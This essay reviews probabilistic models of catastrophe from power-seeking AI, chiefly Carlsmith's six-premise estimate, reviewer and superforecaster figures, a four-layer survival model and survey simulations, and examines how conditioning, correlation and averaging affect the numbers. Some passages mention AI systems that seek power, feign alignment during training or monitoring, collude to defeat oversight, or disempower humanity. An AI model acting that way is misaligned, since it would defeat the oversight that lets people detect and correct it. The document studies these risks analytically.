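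On the other hand, a disaster can provoke a stronger response. Carlsmith mentions product recalls, new regulation and international bans, and points out that nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in some countries. A forecaster who answers the fifth premise without imagining that the fourth is true misses both effects, so the answer could be too low or too high. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the report, suggested treating warning shots as a separate variable, which would make the common cause of the two premises explicit.

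Two other reviewers suggested that the first and third premises may be linked. The philosopher David Wallace suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. An anonymous software engineer thought that making AI more capable might require better control over its decisions. If they are right, alignment will be easier than it looks today if APS systems are feasible, so properly conditioning on the first premise would lower the probability of the third. The objection that multiplication gives too low an answer therefore assumes that most of the premises make one another more likely.

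#### Reluctance to give high probabilities

People hesitate to give 99% to a claim about the future, even when it is close to certain. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* points out that anyone could pad an argument with conditions that are almost sure to hold. Ten such conditions would cut the final estimate by about 10% if each were given 99%, and by 40% if each were given 95%. The result therefore depends on how finely someone happens to split the question.

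Using fewer premises reduces the problem. Nate Soares, another reviewer, gave only three probabilities, which multiply to 77%: 85% for timelines, 95% for alignment difficulty given timelines, and 95% for catastrophe given both. But Soares was far more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the substance, so the number of premises explains little of the gap between 77% and 5%.

Carlsmith's own three-premise version assigns 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, the same rounded figure as in his six-premise version. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. The shorter version requires less to be true, so its probability should be at least as high as the longer version's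 5.1%, though the discrepancy is small enough to be due to rounding. A better test would give each version to a different group of people who had seen neither.

#### Catastrophe when a premise is false

The product is a lower bound because some catastrophes would not need all six premises. Carlsmith's examples include developers who build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and systems that seek power but don't meet his definition of APS. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases. This implies that all six premises hold in 72% to 84% of the catastrophes he has in mind (5.1 / 7.1 and 5.1 / 6.1).

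Defenders of the method have since argued that this share should be high, because the conclusion usually implies the premises. If misaligned AI has permanently disempowered humanity, AI systems with considerable abilities exist, and some of them have sought power and done great damage. The fourth and fifth premises nearly describe the outcome. Only the second and third could easily be false in a world where the catastrophe happened. Even if one or both were false in half of those worlds, the correct estimate would be about 10%, or twice the product.

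This defence works for the outcome Carlsmith chose, a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, but not for every existential catastrophe AI could cause. He explicitly excludes cases where AI gives too much power to the wrong people. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. An anonymous computer scientist objected that the report's framing leaves out correlations between misalignment and human misuse of AI. If a shared cause such as weak regulation makes both more likely, adding a separate estimate of misuse risk to Carlsmith's 5% would count some worlds twice.

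### The invited reviewers

Carlsmith's employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked people to review the report and had published twelve reviews by July 2023. The overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Six were below 3% and six were above. The table shows estimates from six of the reviewers who gave a probability for every premise.

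| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
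| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Moderate disagreements about individual premises can multiply into a large disagreement about the overall estimate. Kokotajlo's answer is five times Garfinkel's on alignment difficulty and higher by a smaller factor on every other premise, but the product of Kokotajlo's answers is more than 100 times Garfinkel's. Thorstad's estimate, by contrast, is low almost entirely because of two very low answers, on alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

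Thorstad still holds the sceptical position behind those numbers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis, which is roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. The paper concludes that none of these defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking.

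Most of the reviewers' overall figures are the products of their answers, so they cannot be used to check whether multiplying distorts the estimate. Two reviewers compared the product with what they would otherwise have believed. In *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel reports being surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, when he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the large number of conditions might have biased the result downwards even if the argument needs them all, and Carlsmith agreed this was possible. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%, partly to allow for the multiple-stage fallacy.

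These two cases fit the charge of downward bias, although they do not show which number is better. In first guessing a couple of percent, Garfinkel might have overlooked how many things have to go wrong. Rohin Shah reported no such surprise. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah describes assigning probabilities to the premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and getting 3%, then raising this to about 4% after deciding that the figure for high-impact failures had been too low.

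Reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability also tended to give the others higher probabilities. Across reviewers, 13 of the 15 correlations between answers to pairs of premises are positive. This is weak evidence because there are so few reviewers, and it describes their outlooks, not the events themselves. The pattern still matters to a reader who is unsure which reviewer to believe. Suppose the reader initially trusts Kokotajlo and Garfinkel equally, and the first three premises then come true. Kokotajlo gave that combination 52% and Garfinkel gave it 3.6%, so the reader should now put 94% of their trust in Kokotajlo. The reader's probability for the fourth premise should then be 87%, well above the 70% midway between the two reviewers' answers. The same problem arises in simulations that use Carlsmith's premises.

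### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered separately. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could add their own judgements. After a final round of updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest answer to each question.

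| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

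The May 2023 group gave the first three premises together about twice the probability Carlsmith did, but gave the last three together only about a fiftieth of his. They expected powerful systems and serious alignment problems, but also expected people to contain the damage. Part of the difference concerns values. Carlsmith thinks whether permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe is largely a philosophical question, and he is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their probability for all six premises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

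#### Why the product and the stated figure differ

The stated 1% is about five times the product, but the gap ran the other way in September 2022, when the product of the medians was 0.9% and the median stated probability was 0.3%. The multiple-stage fallacy, in which forecasters give low probabilities to the separate premises and a more sensible one to the whole question, could explain the first gap but not the September 2022 one.

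One candidate is the use of medians, because multiplying the median answers does not generally give the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. The forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%, so the two results can differ even when no forecaster has made a mistake.

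In the real data from September 2022, the effect went in the opposite direction. Twenty of the forecasters gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median gives about 0.14%, while multiplying the medians gives 0.9%. How the answers were combined therefore changed the result by a factor of about six, apart from any question of conditioning.

About a dozen of the 21 forecasters stated an overall probability that matched the product of their own answers, but others gave a different figure. One whose answers multiply to 0.007% stated 5%, and another whose answers multiply to 0.4% stated 15%. The use of medians cannot explain these gaps, because each is within one person's answers. These two forecasters may have failed to condition on the earlier premises, included catastrophes in which some of the premises are false, or read the overall question as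 a broader one.

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* explains that Good Judgment added a survey question about the multiple-stage fallacy. The question described the fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their premise probabilities differed from the probability they would have given directly to a catastrophe in which all six premises are true. This is a good question because both numbers are for the same outcome. If they differ, the forecaster's answers are inconsistent, and paths to catastrophe outside the premises cannot explain the difference.

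#### The answer to a different question

The same superforecasters gave a 6% probability that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its future potential by 2200 through losing control of AGI, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. This is thirty times the product of their probabilities for the six premises, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 6% is conditional on AGI arriving, allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and does not require those premises to hold.

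The condition that AGI arrives by 2070 explains some of the gap. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the probability that AGI arrives by then and leads to catastrophe by 2200 is 0.4 × 6% = 2.4%. That is not far from their 1% for a catastrophe by 2070, given the later deadline. They also gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith accepts that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large difference in probability. If the forecasters saw AGI as the higher bar, then assuming AGI also means assuming more capable systems, which should raise the risk further.

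Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far their record on short-term questions carried over to long-term ones. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does. But he recognised that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then to be consistent, he should be less worried after seeing lower ones.

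### Updating when the first premises come true

These estimates date from 2021 to 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. A reader who thinks that the first two premises are now settled can set both to 100%. Carlsmith's remaining figures then give:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%

The same change barely affects the superforecasters' product, raising it from 0.21% to 0.29%, because they already thought the first two premises likely. Thorstad's product rises from 0.00002% to about 0.00015%. In both cases, almost all of the doubt is about the later premises.

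Whether the first two premises are settled depends on how one reads them. Carlsmith warns that his premises are not precise enough for a prediction market. For example, heavy spending on AI agents is evidence of strong incentives, but an agent can be profitable without the strategic awareness that his definition requires.

The 9.9% is correct for someone who accepts Carlsmith's figures and learns only that the first two premises are true. His probabilities for the later premises already assume the first two, so they need no adjustment. In practice, anyone who learned this would also learn when the systems arrived, how developers built them and how the systems behave, and any of these facts could change the probabilities of the later premises.

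The date matters because Carlsmith's figures for the later premises cover every arrival date up to 2070. In explaining his 40% for alignment difficulty, he says that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive after only a few years, researchers will have had much less time. Early arrival may also indicate that capabilities are growing fast, perhaps because AI is automating AI research. Carlsmith expects rapid growth to leave the world less time to learn from and correct failures, which makes disempowerment more likely. The speed of progress is then a common cause of the first, third and fifth premises.

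There are also reasons to revise downwards. If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble the systems researchers already study, so today's safety research is more likely to apply to them. The third and fourth premises would also become less likely if capable agents were widely used for a long time and rarely sought power. This evidence would be weaker if the agents could be hiding their aims until they had a better chance of success.

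Modest revisions to the premises' probabilities change the estimate considerably. If early arrival raises the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 50% each, the estimate is 15%. If the evidence lowers both to 30%, the estimate is 5.6%, close to Carlsmith's original figure, even though two of the six premises have come true.

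## Counting the ways humanity could survive

Carlsmith lists the conditions for a catastrophe, but a model can instead list the things that might prevent one. Cappelen and colleagues do this in *AI Survival Stories*, partly because they want people who dismiss the risk to explain how they expect humanity to survive.

### Four layers of protection

The model has four layers, in this order:

1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
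2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

"Doom" here covers three outcomes at any time in the next few thousand years: extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI governs the world but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. Carlsmith estimated the risk of permanent disempowerment by 2070, so the two models' results are not directly comparable.

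To get the probability of doom, Cappelen and colleagues multiply four failure probabilities, each conditional on the failure of all the earlier layers:

P(doom) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails given 1 fails) × P(3 fails given 1 and 2 fail) × P(4 fails given 1, 2 and 3 fail)

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, one at a time. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads, and each coin after the first is tossed only if the one before it lands tails. The table shows three of their imagined forecasters.

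| Chance that the layer works if all earlier ones fail | Pessimist | Strong optimist | "Alignment fan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| Alignment | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Oversight | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| Probability of doom | 0.9⁴ = 65.6% | 0.1⁴ = 0.01% | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6% |

A "moderate optimist" who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% chance that all four fail. Another forecaster gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. The paper reports the resulting range as roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴), because 24% is the result for five layers.

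Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to bring the risk down to 5% or lower. The required chance of alignment succeeding depends on how likely oversight is to work after alignment has failed. If that likelihood is 50%, the chance of alignment succeeding must also be at least 50%. If the failure of alignment cuts oversight's chance to 20%, it must be about 69%.

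The paper's introduction describes the challenges facing each survival story as "structurally independent", but Cappelen and colleagues later acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. For example, AI systems that compete with people for resources or control have a reason to harm people and are also harder to oversee. The formula accounts for this overlap only if the forecaster lowers the chance assigned to oversight accordingly.

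### Could four layers amount to two?

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) objects that some of the layers may depend on others. During the Covid pandemic, governments closed borders, households kept sick members apart and individuals washed their hands, and each measure could work without the others. With AI, one layer might not exist if another fails, so although the model counts four layers, "there might only be two".

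Ignoring dependence between layers can make the probability of doom look too low. As an extreme case, suppose each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working when nothing is known about the others, but the two plateaus always succeed or fail together, and so do alignment and oversight. There are then effectively two independent layers, and the probability of doom is 25%. Multiplying the four marginal probabilities of failure gives 6.25%, a quarter of the correct figure. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 25%, because the second layer is certain to fail if the first does, and the fourth if the third does.

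The table also includes a less extreme case, in which competent institutions are a common cause of success in the last three layers. Each of those layers has an 80% chance of working if institutions are competent and a 20% chance if they are not, and institutions are equally likely to be competent or not. The technical plateau is independent of the rest.

| Relationship between the layers | Chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have | Probability of doom |
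|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% |
| Institutions affect the last three | 50%, 50%, 68%, 76% | 13% |
| Two pairs that succeed or fail together | 50%, 100%, 50%, 100% | 25% |

Every layer in the table has a marginal probability of 50%. The objection therefore holds against multiplying marginal probabilities, but not against multiplying conditional ones.

Grossi accepts that the formula is already conditional, but argues that people with no strong opinion will still put the wrong numbers into it. They might give oversight a 50% chance of success without noticing that some kinds of oversight use aligned AI to watch other AI, and so are unavailable if alignment has failed. Grossi assumes that these methods account for half of oversight's chance of success. Removing them leaves 25% and raises the probability of doom from 6.25% to 9.4%. A ban on powerful AI is also a crude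 form of oversight, and it has also failed by this stage. If oversight's chance is divided equally among methods that need alignment, methods that need a ban and methods that need neither, a third of the original 50% remains, and the probability of doom is 10.4%.

The warning is fair, but the moderate optimist's 50% is defined as the chance that oversight works given that the other layers have failed. A forecaster who applied that condition has already excluded methods that need aligned AI, and should not exclude them again.

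The 25% also depends on an unstated assumption that oversight is equally likely to work whether or not alignment fails. Of 100 equally likely worlds in which both plateaus have failed, alignment fails in 50, and oversight without aligned AI works in 25. If those 25 are spread evenly, half of them are among the 50 worlds where alignment fails, and oversight has a 25% chance there. But Cappelen and colleagues define oversight as a rescue from misaligned AI, so all 25 would be among those 50 worlds, and oversight's chance there would still be 50%.

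Grossi's point is most useful as advice on how to frame the question. Before estimating a probability for oversight, a forecaster can list the methods that would still be available in a world with powerful, misaligned AI and no ban. Carlsmith's worry about incomplete conditioning also applies here, since a forecaster who does not fully imagine the earlier layers failing will underestimate the probability of doom.

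### When one layer affects another

A failed attempt at one layer can weaken a later one. Grossi imagines that an accident leads to a ban and funding for AI research dries up, but a powerful system eventually emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People understand it poorly because they stopped studying AI, so oversight is less likely to work. The system might also see the attempted ban as evidence that humans are a threat.

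Grossi considers this effect largely missing from the model. The formula can include it as an average. Suppose that the first three layers have failed, and that people are equally likely to have tried a ban or not. If oversight has a 20% chance of working after an attempted ban and 50% otherwise, the right number for the fourth layer is 35%. But a government deciding whether to attempt a ban needs the two figures separately, so the average is little help. Cappelen and colleagues recognise this in a footnote, suggesting that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to decisions.

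Success in one layer can also undermine another. In a scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If bans usually follow accidents, and oversight prevents accidents, then the absence of a ban is some evidence that oversight has been working. This would make bans and oversight negatively dependent, while competent institutions would create positive dependence by making both more likely to succeed. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

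The model also assumes that one working layer is enough for humanity to survive. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions this in a reply to the paper, using Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military, making them more fragile until a shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which can happen even if no single bank is powerful enough to cause it.

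A technical plateau would not rule out an accumulative catastrophe, because weaker AI could cause one. The moderate optimist gives the plateau a 50% chance. If such a catastrophe had a 10% chance even with the plateau, it would add five percentage points to the risk of doom, raising it from 6.25% to 11.25%. An accumulative catastrophe might also make a ban less likely, since a system that is slowly losing resilience may produce few accidents until it is close to collapse.

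Humanity might also survive in some way that is not on the list. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a layer for "other survival stories", but Grossi points out that nobody knows what probability to give it. One extra layer with a 50% chance of success halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%, and four such layers reduce it to 0.4%. These figures assume that the unknown layers can succeed when the known ones fail. If whatever defeats the first four layers would also defeat the others, the risk stays at 6.25%.

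### Overlap among alignment techniques

The model treats alignment as one layer, but developers may combine several techniques to achieve it. Dung and Mai's comparison of seven techniques with seven conditions for failure therefore gives a more detailed view of that layer. For each pair, they asked whether the condition would give the technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The table shows the counts of their answers.

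| Condition | Techniques vulnerable, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| AI systems start pretending to be aligned early in training | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 | 1 |
| Training on a narrow task makes a system misbehave in many other areas | 4 | 0 |
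| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| Systems generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |

Dung and Mai attribute most of the weaknesses shared by the three cheap techniques described earlier to the standard training process they all build on. Two of them, learning from AI feedback and training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements, are also vulnerable to collusion, so they have exactly the same six weaknesses. Using both may therefore add little protection over using one.

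The only technique that avoids dangerous generalisation is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Its main weakness is that it would probably be less capable than ordinary AI for the foreseeable future. Competition between developers would make them less willing to accept lower capability, and would also make a ban harder to agree on. Scientist AI shares the fewest weaknesses with other alignment techniques, but it may share an important one, vulnerability to competition, with the cultural plateau.

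Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing techniques. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. If a second technique fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, there is a 5% chance that both fail. If the second instead fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, that chance is 3%.

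Some techniques may not work together at all. AI debate and iterated amplification both assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but developers today mostly train for ability first. A list of seven techniques may therefore provide fewer than seven layers of protection, because some may be alternatives to one another.

The comparison provides little evidence about the overlap between alignment and oversight, the pair that matters most to Grossi's objection. Dung and Mai compared only techniques that make systems safe through training and design, leaving out monitoring and safety evaluations. Early deception could plausibly defeat monitoring and evaluations too, because a system that pretends to be aligned in training has the same reason to pretend when someone is monitoring it.

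### Must everything go right, or is one route enough?

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares (So8res) argues that humanity survives only if many things go right, and rejects the idea that it has several independent chances. He therefore puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He says at least one leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, and researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation must also be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under intense pressure, without leaking its technology.

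Soares recognises that multiplying the separate chances of clearing each hurdle would be the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. The hurdles are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Listing more hurdles cannot push his estimate of the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence.

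To illustrate this floor, suppose there is a 5% chance that humanity is competent enough to clear every hurdle, and that otherwise it has an independent 50% chance at each. The chance of survival is then 5.1% with ten hurdles and 5.0% with twenty. The marginal probability of clearing each hurdle is 52.5%, so a forecaster who assumed independence would get 0.16% for ten hurdles and about one in 400,000 for twenty.

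Soares's pessimism therefore depends on his view that humanity is unlikely to become competent in time, not on multiplying a long list of small chances. His main evidence for this view is the US government's response to Covid. He also expects a warning from an AI accident to do little good, since Covid was a warning about pandemics and people responded badly to it. Someone who trusts institutions more could accept his whole list and still be much more hopeful.

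He names time as a second common cause in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where he gave the three probabilities that multiply to 77%. Most of the remaining 23% comes from the possibility that advanced AI takes longer than he expects, and he would give much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. More time would help with many of the hurdles at once. He also describes success as a "pivotal action", such as using an AI system to prevent any other AI from destroying the world.

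In his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland made the related complaint that its premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular AI system, or group of systems, will disempower humanity. Lifland would instead ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system, much as a board-game player aims for a position from which winning is likely. One such state might combine an agreement to slow AI development with safe AI systems that police dangerous ones. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important, but thought that asking about good outcomes more broadly would raise too many other questions, such as how people might misuse aligned AI.

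Lifland's framing draws attention to dependence between one year and the next. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% every year and the years are independent. The risk over a thousand years is then 63%. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the world is already permanently safe and a 10% chance that it faces a 1% risk every year. The risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the risk over a thousand years is only 10%.

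Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such a state would last. They expect small risks to accumulate unless those risks are perfectly correlated, and they expect researchers to keep building more powerful systems as long as the existing ones seem safe. Each new system could bring back the danger. If they are right, the first calculation is more accurate, and surviving the first few years is only weak evidence that humanity will survive the next thousand.

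Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is more optimistic about unplanned success. In *Success without dignity*, which draws on conversations with Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, he gives humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stops growing and makes no surprising discoveries. Developers first have to build roughly human-level AI that is safe, which may be easy. Then the world has to stop anyone from deploying dangerous systems. Several developments could achieve this, including a cheap alignment method that works for more powerful AI, a convincing demonstration of danger that leads to strict monitoring, or a lasting advantage for defenders in cybersecurity.

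Both stages are necessary, but success in the first makes success in the second much more likely, because safe AI systems could do safety research and help monitor dangerous ones. Suppose the first stage has a 30% chance of success, and the second has a 60% chance if the first succeeds and 5% if it fails. The chance that both succeed is 18%. The second stage's marginal probability of success is 21.5%, so treating the stages as independent would give 30% × 21.5%, or about 6.5%.

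Karnofsky considers three main objections: AI might quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, human-level ability might be hard to achieve without dangerous goals, and a few misaligned systems might be able to defeat many aligned ones. Karnofsky thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 78% if they are independent and 40% if they are all right or all wrong together. If any one of them would be fatal, the chance of success is 22% in the first case and 60% in the second. Both are compatible with Karnofsky's "more than 10%".

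The two kinds of model give closer estimates when the factors share a strong common cause. Suppose there are four factors, each with a 90% chance of going well in a favourable world and a 10% chance in an unfavourable one, and the world has a 30% chance of being favourable. Each factor then has a 34% chance of going well overall.

| | Independent factors | With the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Survival needs one of the four | 81% | 54% |
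| Survival needs all four | 1.3% | 20% |

Whether one factor is enough or all are necessary changes the chance of survival by a factor of about 60 if the factors are independent, but by a factor of less than three if they share the common cause. In the second case, much of the remaining disagreement would be about how likely the favourable world is, and neither list of factors gives that probability.

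## Survey simulations: what happens when answers are mixed independently

When one person answers every question in a model like Carlsmith's, the product of the answers reflects any links that person saw between the premises. An analyst can instead pool many people's answers and build new forecasts by taking the first answer from one person, the second from another, and so on. This method treats the answers as independent, even if people who give one premise a high probability usually do the same for the rest.

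Bates (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used this method to estimate a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Almost all the people whose answers went into the estimate had put the risk higher. Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-making body. The fund's estimate was 15%, and it considered 3% low enough to justify a major change of direction. The essay won $25,000 in a later contest, though the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

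### From 42 people to 5,000 forecasts

Bates surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, websites where people often discuss AI risk. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions adapt Carlsmith's premises, with three changes: respondents assume that someone invents AGI, there is no 2070 deadline, and a new question separates out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe.

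| Question, assuming the earlier answers are "yes" | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Will there be strong incentives to build and use AGI? | 97.2% |
| Will aligned systems be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive? | 72.8% |
| Will people refrain from deliberately giving AGI a catastrophic task? | 62.5% |
| Will AGI encounter situations that give it the power to do great damage? | 85.1% |
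| Will this grow until AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity? | 57.0% |
| Would that be an existential catastrophe? | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. To see how much the answers' spread mattered, Bates ran a simulation:

1. Choose a respondent at random and take that person's answer to the first question.
2. Choose again at random for each of the other five questions.
3. Multiply the six answers to get one synthetic forecast.
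4. Repeat until there are 5,000 synthetic forecasts.

The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected other civilisations if the galaxy should contain many.

About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. Bates attributes the skew to the fact that a high answer cannot cancel a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% does not raise the product.

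The skew also appeared when Bates used only the self-described experts' answers, or used adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, although in those versions only 35% to 40% of the forecasts were below 3%. It disappeared when Bates let each of Carlsmith's probabilities vary by no more than 1%, which confirms that the skew comes from the wide spread of answers. The headline figure depends heavily on a few very low answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates, responding to a commenter's question about outliers, reran the simulation without the lowest 10% of answers to each question.

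### Two ways to average the forecasts

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 forecasts. Their arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is about 9.6%.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. To find the geometric mean of odds, one converts each of n probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability. For forecasts of 1% and 49%, the odds are 0.010 and 0.961. The square root of their product is 0.099, which converts to a probability of 9%. The arithmetic mean of the two forecasts is 25%.

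This average gives extra weight to forecasts near 0% or 100%. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 99% and 99.99% is 83%, but the geometric mean of odds is 99%. That is why the averages in the table, also geometric means of odds, multiply to 18.7%, while the arithmetic means of the same answers multiply to 9.7%. Answers of 0% and 100% have odds of zero and infinity, so Bates changed them to 1% and 99%.

Bates considers either average defensible but weakly prefers the geometric mean of odds, which is sensitive to the large difference between 99% and 99.99%. That difference barely affects the arithmetic mean. A commenter added that the geometric mean of odds had outperformed the arithmetic mean and the median in two large comparisons of past forecasts. That is a good reason to use it to combine several people's considered views on one question.

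But Bates also treats the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds, concluding that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. If the forecasts are possible worlds, the overall risk must be their arithmetic mean. If there is a 5% chance of living in a world with at least a 50% risk, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is more than 1.6%.

The choice of average can change a decision. Suppose an event has either a 1% or a 49% chance of happening, with equal probability, and a bet pays $80 if it happens and costs $20 if it does not. The event happens 25% of the time overall, so the bet gains $5 on average. Someone who used the geometric mean of odds, 9%, would expect to lose about $11 and would turn the bet down.

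Bates replied that the full distribution matters more than any average of it, and offered the analogy of a house that has a 1% chance of catching fire each year if a good electrician wired it and a 50% chance if a bad one did. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because the two cases call for very different precautions. This is a good reason to investigate further, but not a reason to use a lower probability of fire in the meantime.

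### What mixing does to the average

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together. Writing E for the average, the covariance of x and y is:

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives E[xy] − E[x]E[y] − E[x]E[y] + E[x]E[y], which simplifies to E[xy] − E[x]E[y]. Rearranging:

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

The earlier formula for two valves with the same unknown failure rate is the special case in which y equals x.

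When each answer comes from a separately chosen person, the covariance is zero, so the arithmetic mean of the product equals the product of the arithmetic means. It can be found without the simulation. Bates checked this at a commenter's suggestion. The arithmetic means of the six answers multiply to 9.74%, and the simulation gave 9.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Another commenter proposed a test of independence: multiply each respondent's own six answers and compare the results with the synthetic forecasts. If the answers were unrelated, the two sets should look much the same. Bates reported these figures:

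| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed independently | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing lowers the arithmetic mean by about 44%. People who gave high answers to one question tended to give high answers to others, and the simulation broke up those combinations. Bates accepted that the method might roughly halve the result, but did not consider this fatal when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

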